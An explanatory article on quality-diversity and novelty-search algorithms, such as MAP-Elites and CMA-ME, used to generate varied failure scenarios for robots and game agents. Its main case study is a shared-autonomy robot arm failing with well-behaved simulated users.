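# Quality-diversity and novelty search for generating varied adversary behaviors

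## Why search for many adversary behaviors, and how the algorithms do it

Quality-diversity (QD) algorithms search for a collection of solutions that behave differently from one another, each performing well compared with similar solutions. They come from evolutionary computation, in which a program copies candidate solutions, alters the copies at random and keeps the better ones. Early work evolved walking gaits for robots and bodies for simulated creatures. The same algorithms can also search for failures. A tester simulates a robot, vehicle, team or controller (the *system under test*) in many *scenarios*, each consisting of a setting and the behavior of whoever the system meets there. The aim is to find a varied set of scenarios in which the system does badly.

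The "adversary" in a scenario can be a hostile opponent, or a person or place that causes trouble by accident. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm that helps a cook steam vegetables. The cook empties the boiling water into the sink, and the arm puts the pot back on the stove. The pair does well in a user study. Later, the arm works in a home where the stove is far from the sink, and one day the cook forgets to empty the pot. The arm lifts it, stretches toward the stove, reaches the limit of its motors and drops the boiling water. The failure requires both a full pot and a long reach, a combination that a user study with a handful of participants in one kitchen will easily miss.

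### The trouble with a single worst case

Any automatic search needs a score to raise. Here that score, the *fitness*, usually measures how badly the system under test does. The standard tool for raising a score is an optimizer, which can find a bad scenario but tends to return just one, or a cluster of near copies. Such methods make new candidates from the best ones so far, so the population soon gathers around a single fitness peak. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes this problem in an earlier project that evolved soft-bodied robots. The published robots looked varied because they came from separate runs, but most of the bodies within any one run were alike.

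Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space*. They ran CMA-ES, one of the strongest general-purpose optimizers, on a simple bowl-shaped test function of 20 variables and recorded where its candidates fell on a two-dimensional map of behavior. The optimizer came within a millionth of a point of the perfect score of 100, but its candidates covered only 14% of the map. With 100 variables, they covered only 7%.

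Suppose the system under test is a patrol robot, and the worst intruder the optimizer finds sprints straight at the door. After the engineers fix that weakness, they still do not know whether the robot would miss an intruder who creeps along the wall, because the search stopped producing such intruders as soon as sprinting ones scored higher.

Running the optimizer again from another start sometimes leads to a different peak, as it did with the soft robots, but nothing makes the runs find different peaks. Random sampling also covers little of the range of possible scenarios, because many features that a tester cares about, such as the mean distance between objects in a room, are averages over many inputs, and such averages cluster around a central value. If a feature is the mean of n independent numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, its standard deviation is 1/√(12n). For n = 100 that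 is about 0.03, so roughly 95% of random scenarios fall between 0.44 and 0.56, and a tester would practically never see one near 0.1 or 0.9. Fontaine and colleagues and Nikolaidis both cite this clustering as a reason to search deliberately for scenarios in the sparse regions.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, took the most radical way out and dropped the fitness score altogether. Their *novelty search* rewards a candidate for behaving unlike anything the search has produced before. The experimenter first chooses a *behavior descriptor*, meaning a list of measured features by which two candidates count as alike or different, and a way of computing the distance between two descriptors. The novelty of a candidate x is then its mean distance to its k nearest neighbors:

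ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, k

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbor of x, and k is the number of neighbors, which the experimenter chooses by trial. With k = 3 and neighbors at distances 1, 2 and 6, the novelty is 3. A candidate scores higher the farther it is from its nearest neighbors.

The neighbors come from the current population and a permanent archive. A candidate enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a set threshold when it first appears, so the archive records where the search has been. Without it, the population could leave a region, drift back later and be rewarded again for the same behaviors. The rest of the evolutionary algorithm is unchanged, and the highest-scoring candidates still reproduce.

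A search can reach a goal by ignoring it when a score that measures closeness to the goal leads the search in the wrong direction, a problem the field calls deception. Lehman and Stanley compare it to the woven finger trap, which tightens when the fingers pull apart and loosens when they push together. In their main experiment, a small neural network steers a simulated robot through a maze, using six distance sensors and a rough compass toward the goal. The ordinary fitness score is how close the robot ends up to the goal, and the harder of their two mazes has dead ends that are close to the goal in a straight line. A controller that drives into such a dead end outscores one that has started along the true path, so evolution settles on controllers that end up in the dead end.

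For novelty search, the descriptor was the robot's final position. Once some robots have ended in a given corner, another that ends there scores almost nothing, so selection favors controllers that end somewhere else. In the hard maze, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs. The goal-seeking version of the same algorithm found one in 3 of 40, no better than selecting parents at random (4 of 40). Both methods always solved the easier maze, but novelty search needed about a third as many evaluations.

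The intermediate results that make this possible are called *stepping stones*. They may be poor solutions themselves, but they are a small change away from better ones. Stepping stones also matter when a two-legged robot learns to walk. Rewarding distance favors robots that fall as far forward as possible, which doesn't lead to walking. If the search rewards novelty instead, it favors new ways of falling until those run out, and then a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

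Novelty search can fail in open spaces. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two walls of the hard maze, so that a robot could wander into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs and goal-seeking search in 2 of 100, a difference too small to be meaningful. The robot could keep reaching new places without learning anything about the maze. An adversary search in open terrain could fail in the same way, by finding endless new opponent positions that have no bearing on the system under test.

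### Bringing performance back

A more basic problem for a tester is that searching for novelty alone would fill an archive with varied but mostly harmless intruders. Lehman and Stanley (2011) met the same problem in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*. They evolved simulated creatures and defined novelty as a new body shape, but a creature with a new shape might not be able to move.

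If the search rewards speed as well as novelty and every creature competes against every other, the body type that is easiest to make fast takes over. The authors point to nature, where bacteria do not compete directly with bears. Their alternative, *novelty search with local competition*, compares a creature's performance only with that of the creatures most like it. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) describes a version in which the local score is the proportion of a candidate's 20 nearest neighbors that have lower fitness. The algorithm keeps novelty and the local score as separate objectives, and one candidate outranks another if it is at least as good on both and better on one.

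In the patrol example, a creeping intruder would now compete only with other creepers, not with sprinters. Because the population has a fixed size, exploring new niches leaves less effort for perfecting old ones. Lehman and Stanley found that the fittest creatures under local competition were less fit than the fittest under open competition.

### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune kept the idea of local competition but replaced most of the rest of the earlier algorithm. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites), divides the range of each feature in the behavior descriptor into intervals, which split the space of behaviors into *cells*. Each cell keeps the fittest solution found there so far, called its *elite*. The cells and their contents form the *archive*. A tester would run the algorithm as follows.

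1. Generate a batch of random scenarios and simulate them. Put each one in the cell that matches its descriptor, and where several fall in the same cell keep the fittest.
2. Choose a filled cell at random and copy its elite.
3. Vary the copy, for instance by adding small random numbers to its parameters or by mixing in parts of another elite.
4. Simulate the new scenario, and record its fitness and its descriptor.
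5. Look up the cell for that descriptor. If the cell is empty, or if its elite has lower fitness, the new scenario goes in. Otherwise discard it.
6. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Cully (2021), in *Multi-Emitter MAP-Elites*, gives 500 random solutions and 20,000 rounds, each with a batch of new candidates, as examples of typical sizes. The system under test stays the same throughout. (Letting it evolve as well gives coevolution, which has difficulties of its own.)

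Step 4 cannot be skipped. A search is needed because testers usually cannot write a scenario for a chosen cell directly. The descriptor depends on what happens in the simulation. For example, if an intruder turns whenever the robot comes into view, the tester has to run the simulation to find out how many times the intruder turns.

MAP-Elites has less to tune than novelty search. It needs no separate population because the archive also serves as the population, and it doesn't calculate nearest neighbors because a new candidate competes only with the current occupant of its cell. It also has no explicit reward for novelty. Diversity accumulates because an empty cell accepts any candidate and a filled cell never becomes empty again. Mouret and Clune call this *illumination* because the finished archive shows the best achievable score in every region, even where that score is low.

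Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to detect whether an object appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel artificial retina. They sorted the networks into cells by how much wiring they used and how modular they were. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites beat ordinary evolution, novelty search with local competition and random sampling on all four measures. These included the share of cells filled and, more surprisingly, the single best score, which is the only thing ordinary evolution was optimizing. Mouret and Clune labeled the paper a preliminary draft and said they would redo the experiments, so the direction of these differences is more reliable than their size.

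In the same experiment, solutions in some regions of the map served as stepping stones to elites in others. Mouret and Clune traced where the elites came from and found that most had parents in nearby cells, and none in their sample had a parent more than halfway across the map. But the full lineages of four randomly chosen elites passed through many different regions. A search confined to the final region could not have used the ancestors outside it. Mouret and Clune also cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for the cells than separate searches dedicated to each cell did.

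### A worked archive

The following example is invented. Intruders test a patrol robot that guards a warehouse, and fitness is the share of simulated break-ins in which the intruder reaches the stockroom unseen. The behavior descriptor has two features: approach speed (slow, medium or fast) and number of turns on the way (few, some or many). That makes an archive of 3 by 3 cells. The search simulates five intruders in this order:

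| Intruder | Cell | Fitness | What happens | Gain to the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slow, few turns | 0.30 | fills an empty cell | 0.30 |
| 2 | fast, few turns | 0.80 | fills an empty cell | 0.80 |
| 3 | slow, few turns | 0.45 | replaces intruder 1 | 0.15 |
| 4 | fast, few turns | 0.70 | rejected, since 0.80 is already there | 0 |
| 5 | medium, many turns | 0.55 | fills an empty cell | 0.55 |

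The archive now looks like this:

| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few turns | 0.45 | empty | 0.80 |
| Some turns | empty | empty | empty |
| Many turns | empty | 0.55 | empty |

An optimizer would report only intruder 2, with a score of 0.80. Adding the runner-up, intruder 4, would not help much, because he is also fast and goes nearly straight in. MAP-Elites discards intruder 4 and keeps two weaker intruders who get past the robot in other ways. The slow intruder succeeds almost half the time, so the warehouse owner would probably want to know about him. Intruder 5 may well have started as a varied copy of intruder 3, whom an optimizer that selects only for the top score would already have dropped.

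Two numbers summarize an archive. *Coverage* is the share of cells that hold a result, here 3 of 9, or 33%. The *QD-score* adds up the fitness of all the elites, and in the notation of Pugh and colleagues it is

QD-score = Σ Qᵢ, summed over i = 1, …, t

where t is the number of cells, Qᵢ is the highest fitness found in cell i, and an empty cell counts zero. The example gives 0.45 + 0.80 + 0.55 = 1.80, out of a possible 9. The gains in the right-hand column of the first table also add up to 1.80, since each accepted candidate raises the QD-score by exactly its gain.

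Neither coverage nor the QD-score is enough alone. Coverage ignores fitness, so an archive full of intruders that the robot always catches would score 100%. Pugh and colleagues saw something close to this when they ran MAP-Elites in a maze with 1,024 cells and a maximum QD-score of 1,024,000. Most runs scored above 950,000, but three of the 20 filled every cell and scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, because many cells held robots that only drove around inside a dead end. The QD-score doesn't show how many cells are filled or how fit each intruder is, so nine intruders at 0.20 each would also total 1.80. Fitness must also never fall below zero, or filling a cell could lower the total.

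Mouret and Clune write that a cell may stay empty either because no solution with that behavior exists or because the search failed to find one. The archive looks the same in both cases, so the six empty cells in the warehouse example are no evidence that the robot is safe against the behaviors those cells represent.

### Steering the search with CMA-ME

MAP-Elites varies its elites by adding random noise of a fixed size in every direction. CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy), the optimizer from the bowl-shaped test, wastes far fewer candidates. It draws a batch of candidates from a multivariate normal distribution, which can be pictured as an oval cloud of points. The mean m is the cloud's center, and the covariance matrix C sets its shape and tilt. CMA-ES ranks the batch by fitness, moves m to a weighted average of the best candidates, and reshapes C to stretch the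 cloud along directions that have improved fitness, then draws again. It needs no formula for the fitness and no derivatives, so it suits a simulator that returns only a score.

Fontaine and colleagues combined CMA-ES and MAP-Elites in an algorithm called CMA-ME. It runs several copies of CMA-ES at once, called emitters, which all add their results to one shared archive under the MAP-Elites rule. The main change is that an "improvement" emitter ranks its candidates by the gain they bring to the archive, as in the right-hand column of the warehouse table. Candidates that open a new cell come first, ordered by fitness, followed by those that beat an existing elite, ordered by the margin. The cloud of points therefore moves toward candidates that are enlarging or improving the archive. When a whole batch brings no gain, the emitter restarts from a randomly chosen elite. Another kind of emitter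 optimizes fitness alone, and a third searches in a random direction across the behavior space. Cully later mixed the kinds in one search, with a rule that shifts effort toward whichever has recently added the most candidates to the archive.

The most informative comparison used Hearthstone, a two-player card game in which players cannot see each other's hands. Each candidate was a neural network with 104 parameters that scored game positions for a player with a fixed, fairly difficult deck. The archive was a 100 by 100 grid, with one axis for the average number of cards in hand and the other for the average game length in turns. Each method ran five trials of 50,000 candidates each, and every candidate played 200 games against a set of strong opponents.

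| Method | Best win rate | Cells filled | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 43.4% | 16.5% | 15,275 |
| MAP-Elites | 48.6% | 21.2% | 30,122 |
| CMA-ME | 64.1% | 28.9% | 63,396 |

The pure optimizer came last even on win rate. Fontaine and colleagues suggest that the problem is deceptive, because early networks that win a few games tend to rush the opponent, whereas learning to control the board would win more games later. On the bowl-shaped function, where every step uphill leads to the top, the order reversed. With 100 variables, CMA-ES reached 99.9 and MAP-Elites only 95.3. So either a QD search or an optimizer may find the more severe worst case, depending on how directly the score leads there. A tester usually cannot know this beforehand, so if the budget allows, it makes sense to run an optimizer alongside the QD search and add its result to the archive.

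### What a tester has to decide

The user of any of these algorithms must decide what may vary, what counts as failure, and what counts as different. Nikolaidis calls these the scenario parameters, the objective and the measures. In the kitchen example, the parameters would be the positions of the objects and the settings of a simulated cook, and the objective would be poor performance of the task. The measures might be how rationally the cook acts and how far the pot is from the stove.

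*What may vary* limits what the search can find. If the simulated cook always empties the pot, no algorithm will discover the spilled water. For the assistive robot arm in the next section, the search varies both the positions of the objects on the table and the simulated person's behavior. But without constraints, a search that can vary more things will put the pot where the arm cannot reach it or leave it out of the kitchen altogether, and those failures are not evidence of a flaw in the robot. To prevent this, Nikolaidis's group repairs each generated scene with the smallest edit that satisfies a list of constraints. Varying more parameters also slows the search, since the computing time of CMA-ES grows with the square of their number.

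The definition of failure becomes the fitness score, which has to come in degrees. Suppose a test marks each run only as completed or timed out. Every time-out then has the same fitness, and once CMA-ME has filled the cells around it, no candidate brings any gain and the search has no direction. The Hearthstone experiment avoided this by using the difference in health between the players at the end of the game, which changes more smoothly than wins and losses do. CMA-MAE, a later variant, changes the algorithm instead. It gives each cell a threshold t, and a candidate's gain is its fitness f minus t. After each accepted candidate, the threshold moves part of the way toward the new fitness by the rule t ← (1 − α)t + αf, where α lies between 0 and 1. Five candidates in a row with fitness 100 in the same cell would bring gains of 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0 under CMA-ME. Under CMA-MAE, with α = 0.5 and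 a threshold that starts at zero, they would bring 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. The search therefore stays longer where it finds high fitness. Where fitness is the same everywhere, it drifts toward the cells it has visited least, because their thresholds are still low.

*What counts as different* is the hardest of the three to get right. One constraint is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten intervals per feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, call this growth the main drawback of MAP-Elites. Their version fixes the number of cells in advance and spreads them over the space. Nikolaidis objects that with many features, each cell then becomes so large that new candidates may all fall into the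 same one. In practice, most archives have two or three features, which a person has to choose.

A poorly chosen descriptor can make a search less effective. Pugh and colleagues compared two descriptors in two mazes that were larger and more deceptive than the earlier ones. One descriptor was the robot's final position, and the other was the direction it mostly faced during each fifth of its run, which has little to do with reaching the goal. In both mazes, every algorithm that sought diversity of heading alone was worse at finding a way through than plain goal-seeking evolution. Searches that used final position did better than goal-seeking evolution, and those that used both descriptors gave the most dependable results. Speed and number of turns in the warehouse are more like heading than like position, so a search could fill all nine cells with intruders who never get past the robot.

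The features also have to capture differences that matter to the system under test. In *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) used MAP-Elites to build a pool of partners, not opponents, for evaluating players of a cooperative card game. They wanted a pool in which no single fixed strategy would suit every partner, so they picked two features that they expected to demand different responses: how often a partner gives hints, and how much it knows about a card before playing it. The second replaced an earlier measure of risk, which depended on cards that the other player could not see. They describe the resulting agents as diverse specifically with respect to the chosen features. The same limit applies to adversaries, so nine intruders that differ in speed and number of turns may all have come in through the same door.

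## Simulated people who confuse an assistive robot arm

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) was the first paper to use a quality-diversity search to find failures in the interaction between a robot and a person. In its test, a user steers a robot arm with a joystick to grasp one of the bottles on a table. The robot is not told which bottle the user wants, so a program estimates this from the joystick commands and adds movements toward the likely target. This is called shared autonomy. The adversary is a simulated user who wants a particular bottle and has no hostile intent, but whose steering varies in accuracy and sometimes misleads the program.

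### How the assistance works

The program under test uses the hindsight optimization algorithm, which *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) presents as an alternative to systems that help only once they are confident of the user's goal. In a feeding task with several bites of food on a plate, one such system took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold and assisted only 31% of the time. Some help is useful much earlier. For example, if two bottles are ahead of the hand, moving forward brings it closer to both.

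Hindsight optimization repeats two steps 50 times a second. It first updates the probability of each goal g by Bayes' rule:

p(g | inputs) ∝ p(inputs | g) · p(g)

The algorithm treats an input as likely for a goal if it is an efficient way to reach that goal. It then picks the movement with the lowest expected remaining cost, which is the average cost of reaching the goals, weighted by their probabilities. An exact solution would also have to plan for what later inputs might reveal, which is intractable when positions and movements are continuous. The algorithm instead uses hindsight optimization, which assumes the goal will become known at the next instant, so it never moves the arm just to find out what the user wants.

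In user studies by Javdani and colleagues, people reached their goals faster and with less joystick movement with the algorithm than with the older method. Fontaine and Nikolaidis chose the algorithm partly because it was widely used and had performed well in their own work. Its inference and movement also depend on each other so closely that testing them separately would not show how the whole system behaves.

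### The argument against the single worst user

An optimizer that searches for the most damaging user will find one who steadily pushes the joystick in the wrong direction. Fontaine and Nikolaidis object that such a user is easy to find and unlikely to exist. They wanted to know how noisy the user's steering can become before the assistance fails, and how far apart two bottles must be for the robot to identify which one the user wants, neither of which can be learned from a single scenario, however bad.

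They also did not rely on simulating typical users many times, because this mainly shows how the system behaves on average. It seldom produces inputs at the edges of the distribution and never produces inputs that the user model leaves out.

The argument assumes the adversary is an ordinary person. Someone who wants the robot to fail will deliberately look for the worst case, so its rarity among well-meaning users offers no protection. But for an assistive arm in somebody's kitchen, that rarity is a good reason to test other cases first.

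### What the search could vary

Fontaine and Nikolaidis let the search place the bottles anywhere in a 25 by 20 cm area within the arm's reach. To simulate the user, they drew a straight line from the robot's hand to the wanted bottle, marked five evenly spaced waypoints on it, and let the search shift each waypoint sideways by up to 5 cm. A scenario with two bottles consists of nine numbers: four coordinates and five shifts.

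The simulated user pushes the joystick toward the next waypoint with a force proportional to the remaining distance, so the push is strong just after one waypoint and fades on the way to the next. This imitates real users in the pilot studies, who corrected the arm sharply when it strayed and eased off once the robot took over.

Fitness was the time until the hand reached the right bottle, with a limit of 10 seconds. There were three features from which to build a behavior descriptor:

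- **Distance between goals:** how far the wanted bottle is from the nearest other bottle, from 0 to 32 cm in 25 intervals.
- **Variation:** how far the user strays from the straight path, computed as √(d₁² + … + d₅²), where the d's are the five shifts. It runs from 0 to 11 cm in 100 intervals.
- **Rationality:** a number β that a separate calculation estimates from the user's commands. Under the model behind it, the probability of a command is proportional to exp(−β · cost), where the cost is the size of the command plus the distance still left to the bottle afterwards. At β = 0 the commands are random, and as β grows they point ever more exactly at the bottle. The range was 0 to 1,000 in 101 intervals.

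They paired distance with rationality in one archive and with variation in another, with about 2,500 cells in each. They repeated the second pairing with three bottles on the table.

These limits already exclude the absurd user who pushes the wrong way, since every simulated path ends at the right bottle and strays at most 5 cm at any waypoint. An optimizer working within them would also return a fairly plausible person. The experiment can therefore compare how much of the range each method explores.

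### What each method covered

Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with uniform random sampling and with the optimizer CMA-ES. They ran five trials of each method in each behavior space, simulating 10,000 scenarios per trial. The table gives average coverage, followed by the QD-score.

| Method | Distance and rationality, 2 bottles | Distance and variation, 2 bottles | Distance and variation, 3 bottles |
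|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 62.8%; 10,128 | 63.0%; 11,216 | 57.4%; 11,204 |
| Random sampling | 22.3%; 3,464 | 48.4%; 7,782 | 41.9%; 7,586 |
| CMA-ES | 24.8%; 4,540 | 38.9%; 7,422 | 34.5%; 7,265 |

MAP-Elites had the highest coverage and QD-score in all three spaces, and all these differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). This is unsurprising, since MAP-Elites is designed to raise both measures. CMA-ES keeps no archive, so the experimenters sorted its candidates into cells afterwards. It covered less than random sampling in two of the three spaces, even though they had given it a large step size and repeated restarts to encourage exploration.

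Dividing each QD-score by the number of filled cells gives the average time per cell. In the second space, the average is about 7.6 seconds for CMA-ES, 7.1 for MAP-Elites and 6.4 for random sampling, and the order is the same in the other two spaces. So CMA-ES concentrated on bad scenarios. MAP-Elites has a lower average because it also fills cells in which the robot performs well, and those cells matter to a tester who wants to know where the robot starts to perform poorly.

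### Why uniform sampling misses good users

Random sampling did poorly because scenarios spread evenly over the parameters bunch together when sorted by behavior, an effect Fontaine and Nikolaidis call *behavior-space distortion*. The clustering of averages described earlier is one example, and the robot arm results show how much random sampling can miss because of this distortion.

The variation feature combines five shifts, each drawn evenly between −5 and 5 cm. For a user to steer almost perfectly, all five must be close to zero at once. The total variation averages about 6.3 cm, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 cm. The chance that it stays below 1 cm equals the volume of a five-dimensional ball of radius 1 divided by the volume of a five-dimensional cube of side 10:

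(8π²/15) · 1⁵ / 10⁵ ≈ 0.00005

That is about one scenario in 19,000, so a run of 10,000 random scenarios will more often than not contain no such user. The rationality feature distorts the sample even more. One stray waypoint is enough to make a low estimate likely, so most random scenarios fall at the low end of the scale.

MAP-Elites reaches the careful users in small steps. The variation intervals are only about 1 mm wide, so a copy of a stored scenario with a slightly straighter path usually falls into a different cell, and the search can later straighten the path further.

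The rationality coefficient has no natural maximum, and the cutoff at 1,000 made elites pile up at the upper edge of the archive. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest moving the archive's boundaries during the search to fit the scenarios found so far.

### A careful user and two bottles in a row

To interpret the archives, Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed elites from different regions. Two results were easy to predict. When the bottles were far apart and the user steered well, the robot finished quickly. When the user strayed widely, some commands pointed at the wrong bottle, so the robot assigned that bottle a higher probability and moved the arm to it.

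The researchers did not expect the robot to time out with a user who steered almost perfectly. In those scenarios, one bottle stood close behind the other, and the user wanted the one at the back. The arm stopped at the front bottle on its way and stayed there until the 10-second limit ran out, although the simulated user kept steering toward the back one.

They traced the failure to two parts of the program. The first is the cost that it uses both to interpret the user's commands and to choose its own movements. In the version that Javdani and colleagues describe, the cost at distance d from a target is

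- α, if d is greater than a threshold δ
- (α/δ) · d, if d is δ or less.

The cost is constant far from the target and falls to zero close to it. Javdani and colleagues had observed that people move fast at a distance and slow down near the target to line up the hand. They call the function a baseline and by no means the best choice, but it makes the calculation fast enough to run 50 times a second.

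The effect on the goal estimate follows from their formula for the probability of a command u when the hand is at x and the goal is g:

p(u | x, g) = exp(V(x) − Q(x, u))

Here V(x) is the lowest remaining cost from x, and Q(x, u) is the immediate cost plus the lowest remaining cost from wherever u would take the hand. If the push is so weak that the hand would barely move, the two remaining costs cancel, and the probability is roughly exp(−cost). Suppose that α = 1 and the hand is a quarter of the threshold distance from the front bottle. The cost is 0.25 for the front bottle and 1 for the back one, so each update multiplies the odds in favor of the front bottle by exp(0.75), or about 2.1. Ten updates turn odds of 10 to 1 for the back bottle, the correct one, into about 180 to 1 against it, although the user has done nothing to suggest a change of mind.

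Javdani and colleagues had guarded against a similar problem. They estimate the goal only from the user's inputs, since otherwise the estimated probability of a goal would rise merely because the assistance was already moving the hand toward it. But the estimate still depends on the hand's position, which the assistance helps to determine. When one bottle stands behind the other, even a perfectly straight path to the back one takes the hand into the area where the front one counts as easy to reach. Fontaine and Nikolaidis also gave each bottle a single grasping point, on the side facing the robot, so the front bottle's grasping point lies on the way to the back one.

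The second part of the failure is that the program sets the arm's velocity by adding the robot's command to the user's. Once the robot is confident that the user wants the front bottle, its command pulls the hand toward it. The simulated user's command is weak near a waypoint, and the two can cancel out.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested this explanation by removing the part of the cost that falls near a target. The robot then reached the right bottle, both in this scenario and in one where a noisy user had misled it. This is good evidence that the failure comes from the algorithm rather than from a quirk of the simulator. They recommend making the threshold δ proportional to the distance between the objects instead of fixing it in advance. They also mention penalizing movements that make the robot very sure of one goal, and always allowing a small probability that the user has changed goals.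 According to Nikolaidis, the group later used the failures to redesign the cost function and prevent them.

### A decisive feature that nobody had chosen

None of the three features measures whether the bottles stand in a row, but the search still found the failure because it could vary the bottle positions. For a given distance and steering accuracy, it could move one bottle around the other, and each cell kept the slowest arrangement found.

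A failing cell therefore means that at least one arrangement with that distance and steering makes the robot fail. It does not show whether most arrangements do, or only those within a few degrees of a straight line. The experimenters could not tell from the archive that alignment was the cause; they saw it only when they replayed the elites. Fontaine and Nikolaidis propose adding alignment as a feature and searching again, and they expect testers to revise their features after each round of failures. This makes the choice of features less risky than it first seems, as long as somebody looks at individual scenarios and the missing feature is among the parameters.

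Nikolaidis describes a later search of the same task that answers the question about distance more clearly. Its archive has user variation on one axis and the mean distance between objects on the other. There are no time-outs above a certain distance, however noisy the user is, but below it even nearly perfect users fail in some arrangements.

### Whether a real user would get stuck

The simulated user never pushes harder when the arm resists. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that pushing at full strength toward the right bottle frees the arm, and they conclude that a real user could always reach the bottle eventually, but would have to fight the robot to do so.

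Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, tested a similar setup with real people. They put a robot arm in a public walkway and invited passersby to use it to pick up one of two cups filled with candy. The assistance adapted the earlier algorithm by Javdani's group, with the same kind of cost function and a threshold of 5 cm, but it pulled the arm toward three false targets placed around the cups. The arm's motion was the average of the user's command and this misdirected assistance.

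The 30 participants first made four attempts each and grasped a cup in 42 of the 120 trials (35%). Successful trials took 29.9 seconds on average. Aronson and Short then halved the speed and raised the user's share of the command to 80% to make the task easier for the 16 people who had succeeded at most once. That group succeeded in 61 of 64 trials. Across both sets of trials, every participant picked up a cup at least once.

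So people can overpower wrong assistance, but when they share control equally with the robot, they fail more often than they succeed. This setup was harder than the two bottles in a row because the robot did not consider the cups as possible goals, so steering could not correct its estimate. A real user stuck at the front bottle would probably succeed more than 35% of the time. Many would still lose time and patience, and people with limited hand strength, whom such an arm is meant to help, may not be able to push at full strength for long.

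The participants also changed how they steered. Some looked for a position above the cup where their own push and the robot's pull balanced, then lowered the arm. Others first moved the joystick around to learn how the arm responded, which a program that treats every input as a step toward a goal will misread. Success also rose slightly with practice at the same difficulty. Over both sets of four attempts, participants picked up an average of 0.3 more cups in the last two attempts of each set than in the first two. A simulated user who follows fixed waypoints does none of this. The archive may therefore contain failures that a practiced user would avoid, and it lacks the failures that exploratory steering would cause.

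### Collisions when the robot averages two safe commands

Fontaine and Nikolaidis used the same method to compare hindsight optimization with *linear policy blending*, a simpler and very common form of assistance that takes a weighted average of the user's command and the robot's. They gave the robot a weight of 0.6 and the user 0.4.

For this comparison, they put a single bottle on the table with an obstacle between it and the robot, so there was no goal to guess. The search varied the sideways positions of both objects and the five shifts in the user's path. They raised the time limit to 15 seconds and added a yes-or-no feature to the descriptor for whether the hand hit the obstacle. A collision ended the run, so a crash after three seconds had a fitness of only 3. Without separate cells for collisions, slower, harmless scenarios would have replaced most of the crashes in the archive.

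After 20,000 scenarios, the collision half of the archive was densely filled for policy blending and almost empty for hindsight optimization. Some of the collisions involved a nearly perfect user and happened because the user steered around one side of the obstacle and the robot around the other. If the user's command moves the hand left at 3 cm per second and the robot's moves it right at 2, the weighted average is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0, and the hand goes straight into the obstacle. Pete Trautman had predicted this in a 2015 theoretical analysis, and Javdani and colleagues had cited it as a main drawback of blending.

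Total coverage was 69% for blending and 47% for hindsight optimization. Higher coverage is worse for the system under test, because half of the cells were reserved for collisions. A controller that never collides could reach at most 50%.

Among the runs without a collision, the average elite took 7.95 seconds with blending and 6.70 with hindsight optimization. But when the bottle was exactly behind the obstacle, hindsight optimization sometimes made the arm swing back and forth between reaching for the bottle and backing away until time ran out.

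The comparison somewhat favors hindsight optimization. In these runs it treated the user's commands only as evidence about the goal, and there was just one goal, so the robot in effect drove itself around an obstacle whose position it knew. Frequent collisions would therefore have been surprising, and the few that occurred came from delays in the simulator. The collisions under blending are the more useful finding, because they show that the search can rediscover a known theoretical flaw without any information about the algorithm's inner workings.

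### Real arms and realistic people

Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the failures on a real arm, with a person at the joystick, so those failures are not limited to the simulator. The test does not show how often they would happen in daily use, because the person was reproducing scenarios that the search had already found. Fontaine and Nikolaidis had no measure of how realistic the simulated steering was. They suggest a user study that would put bottles in the positions that led to failures and record whether participants steer the same way.

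He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, share the objection to the pure worst case and do measure realism, or at least likeness to a reference. Their robot scratches an itch on a seated person's arm without knowing where the itch is. They train a simulated person to maximize

−R − λ · D

where R is the robot's reward and D grows with the difference between the person's movements and those of a reference human. A second neural network, trained to tell the two apart, supplies the estimate of D. With λ = 0 the simulated person simply sabotages the robot, and with a very large λ the movements match the reference. Training one person for each of many values of λ traces a curve of the worst performance found at each level of naturalness. The result resembles an archive with a single feature. In the bottle experiment the variation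 feature has a similar role, except that it takes a straight path as the standard of normal behavior.

The robot succeeded almost every time with the reference human, but many of the simulated people with naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it fail. He and colleagues then compared the curve with real behavior in virtual reality. Eight novices used the robot normally, and one of the researchers tried to make it fail. At equal naturalness, the search found worse failures than any of these nine people produced. Fifteen other novices compared pairs of movements with similar scores, one from a real user and one from the search, and saw no large difference in how natural they were.

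The reference human was also a simulation, however, so a high score means resemblance to that simulation and only indirectly to people. Further training on the failures still improved the robot. It reduced the area under the curve (lower is better) from 0.630 to 0.473, and the robot still succeeded every time with the reference human. Two existing methods for making such robots more robust reached 0.584 and 0.668, and both lowered the success rate.

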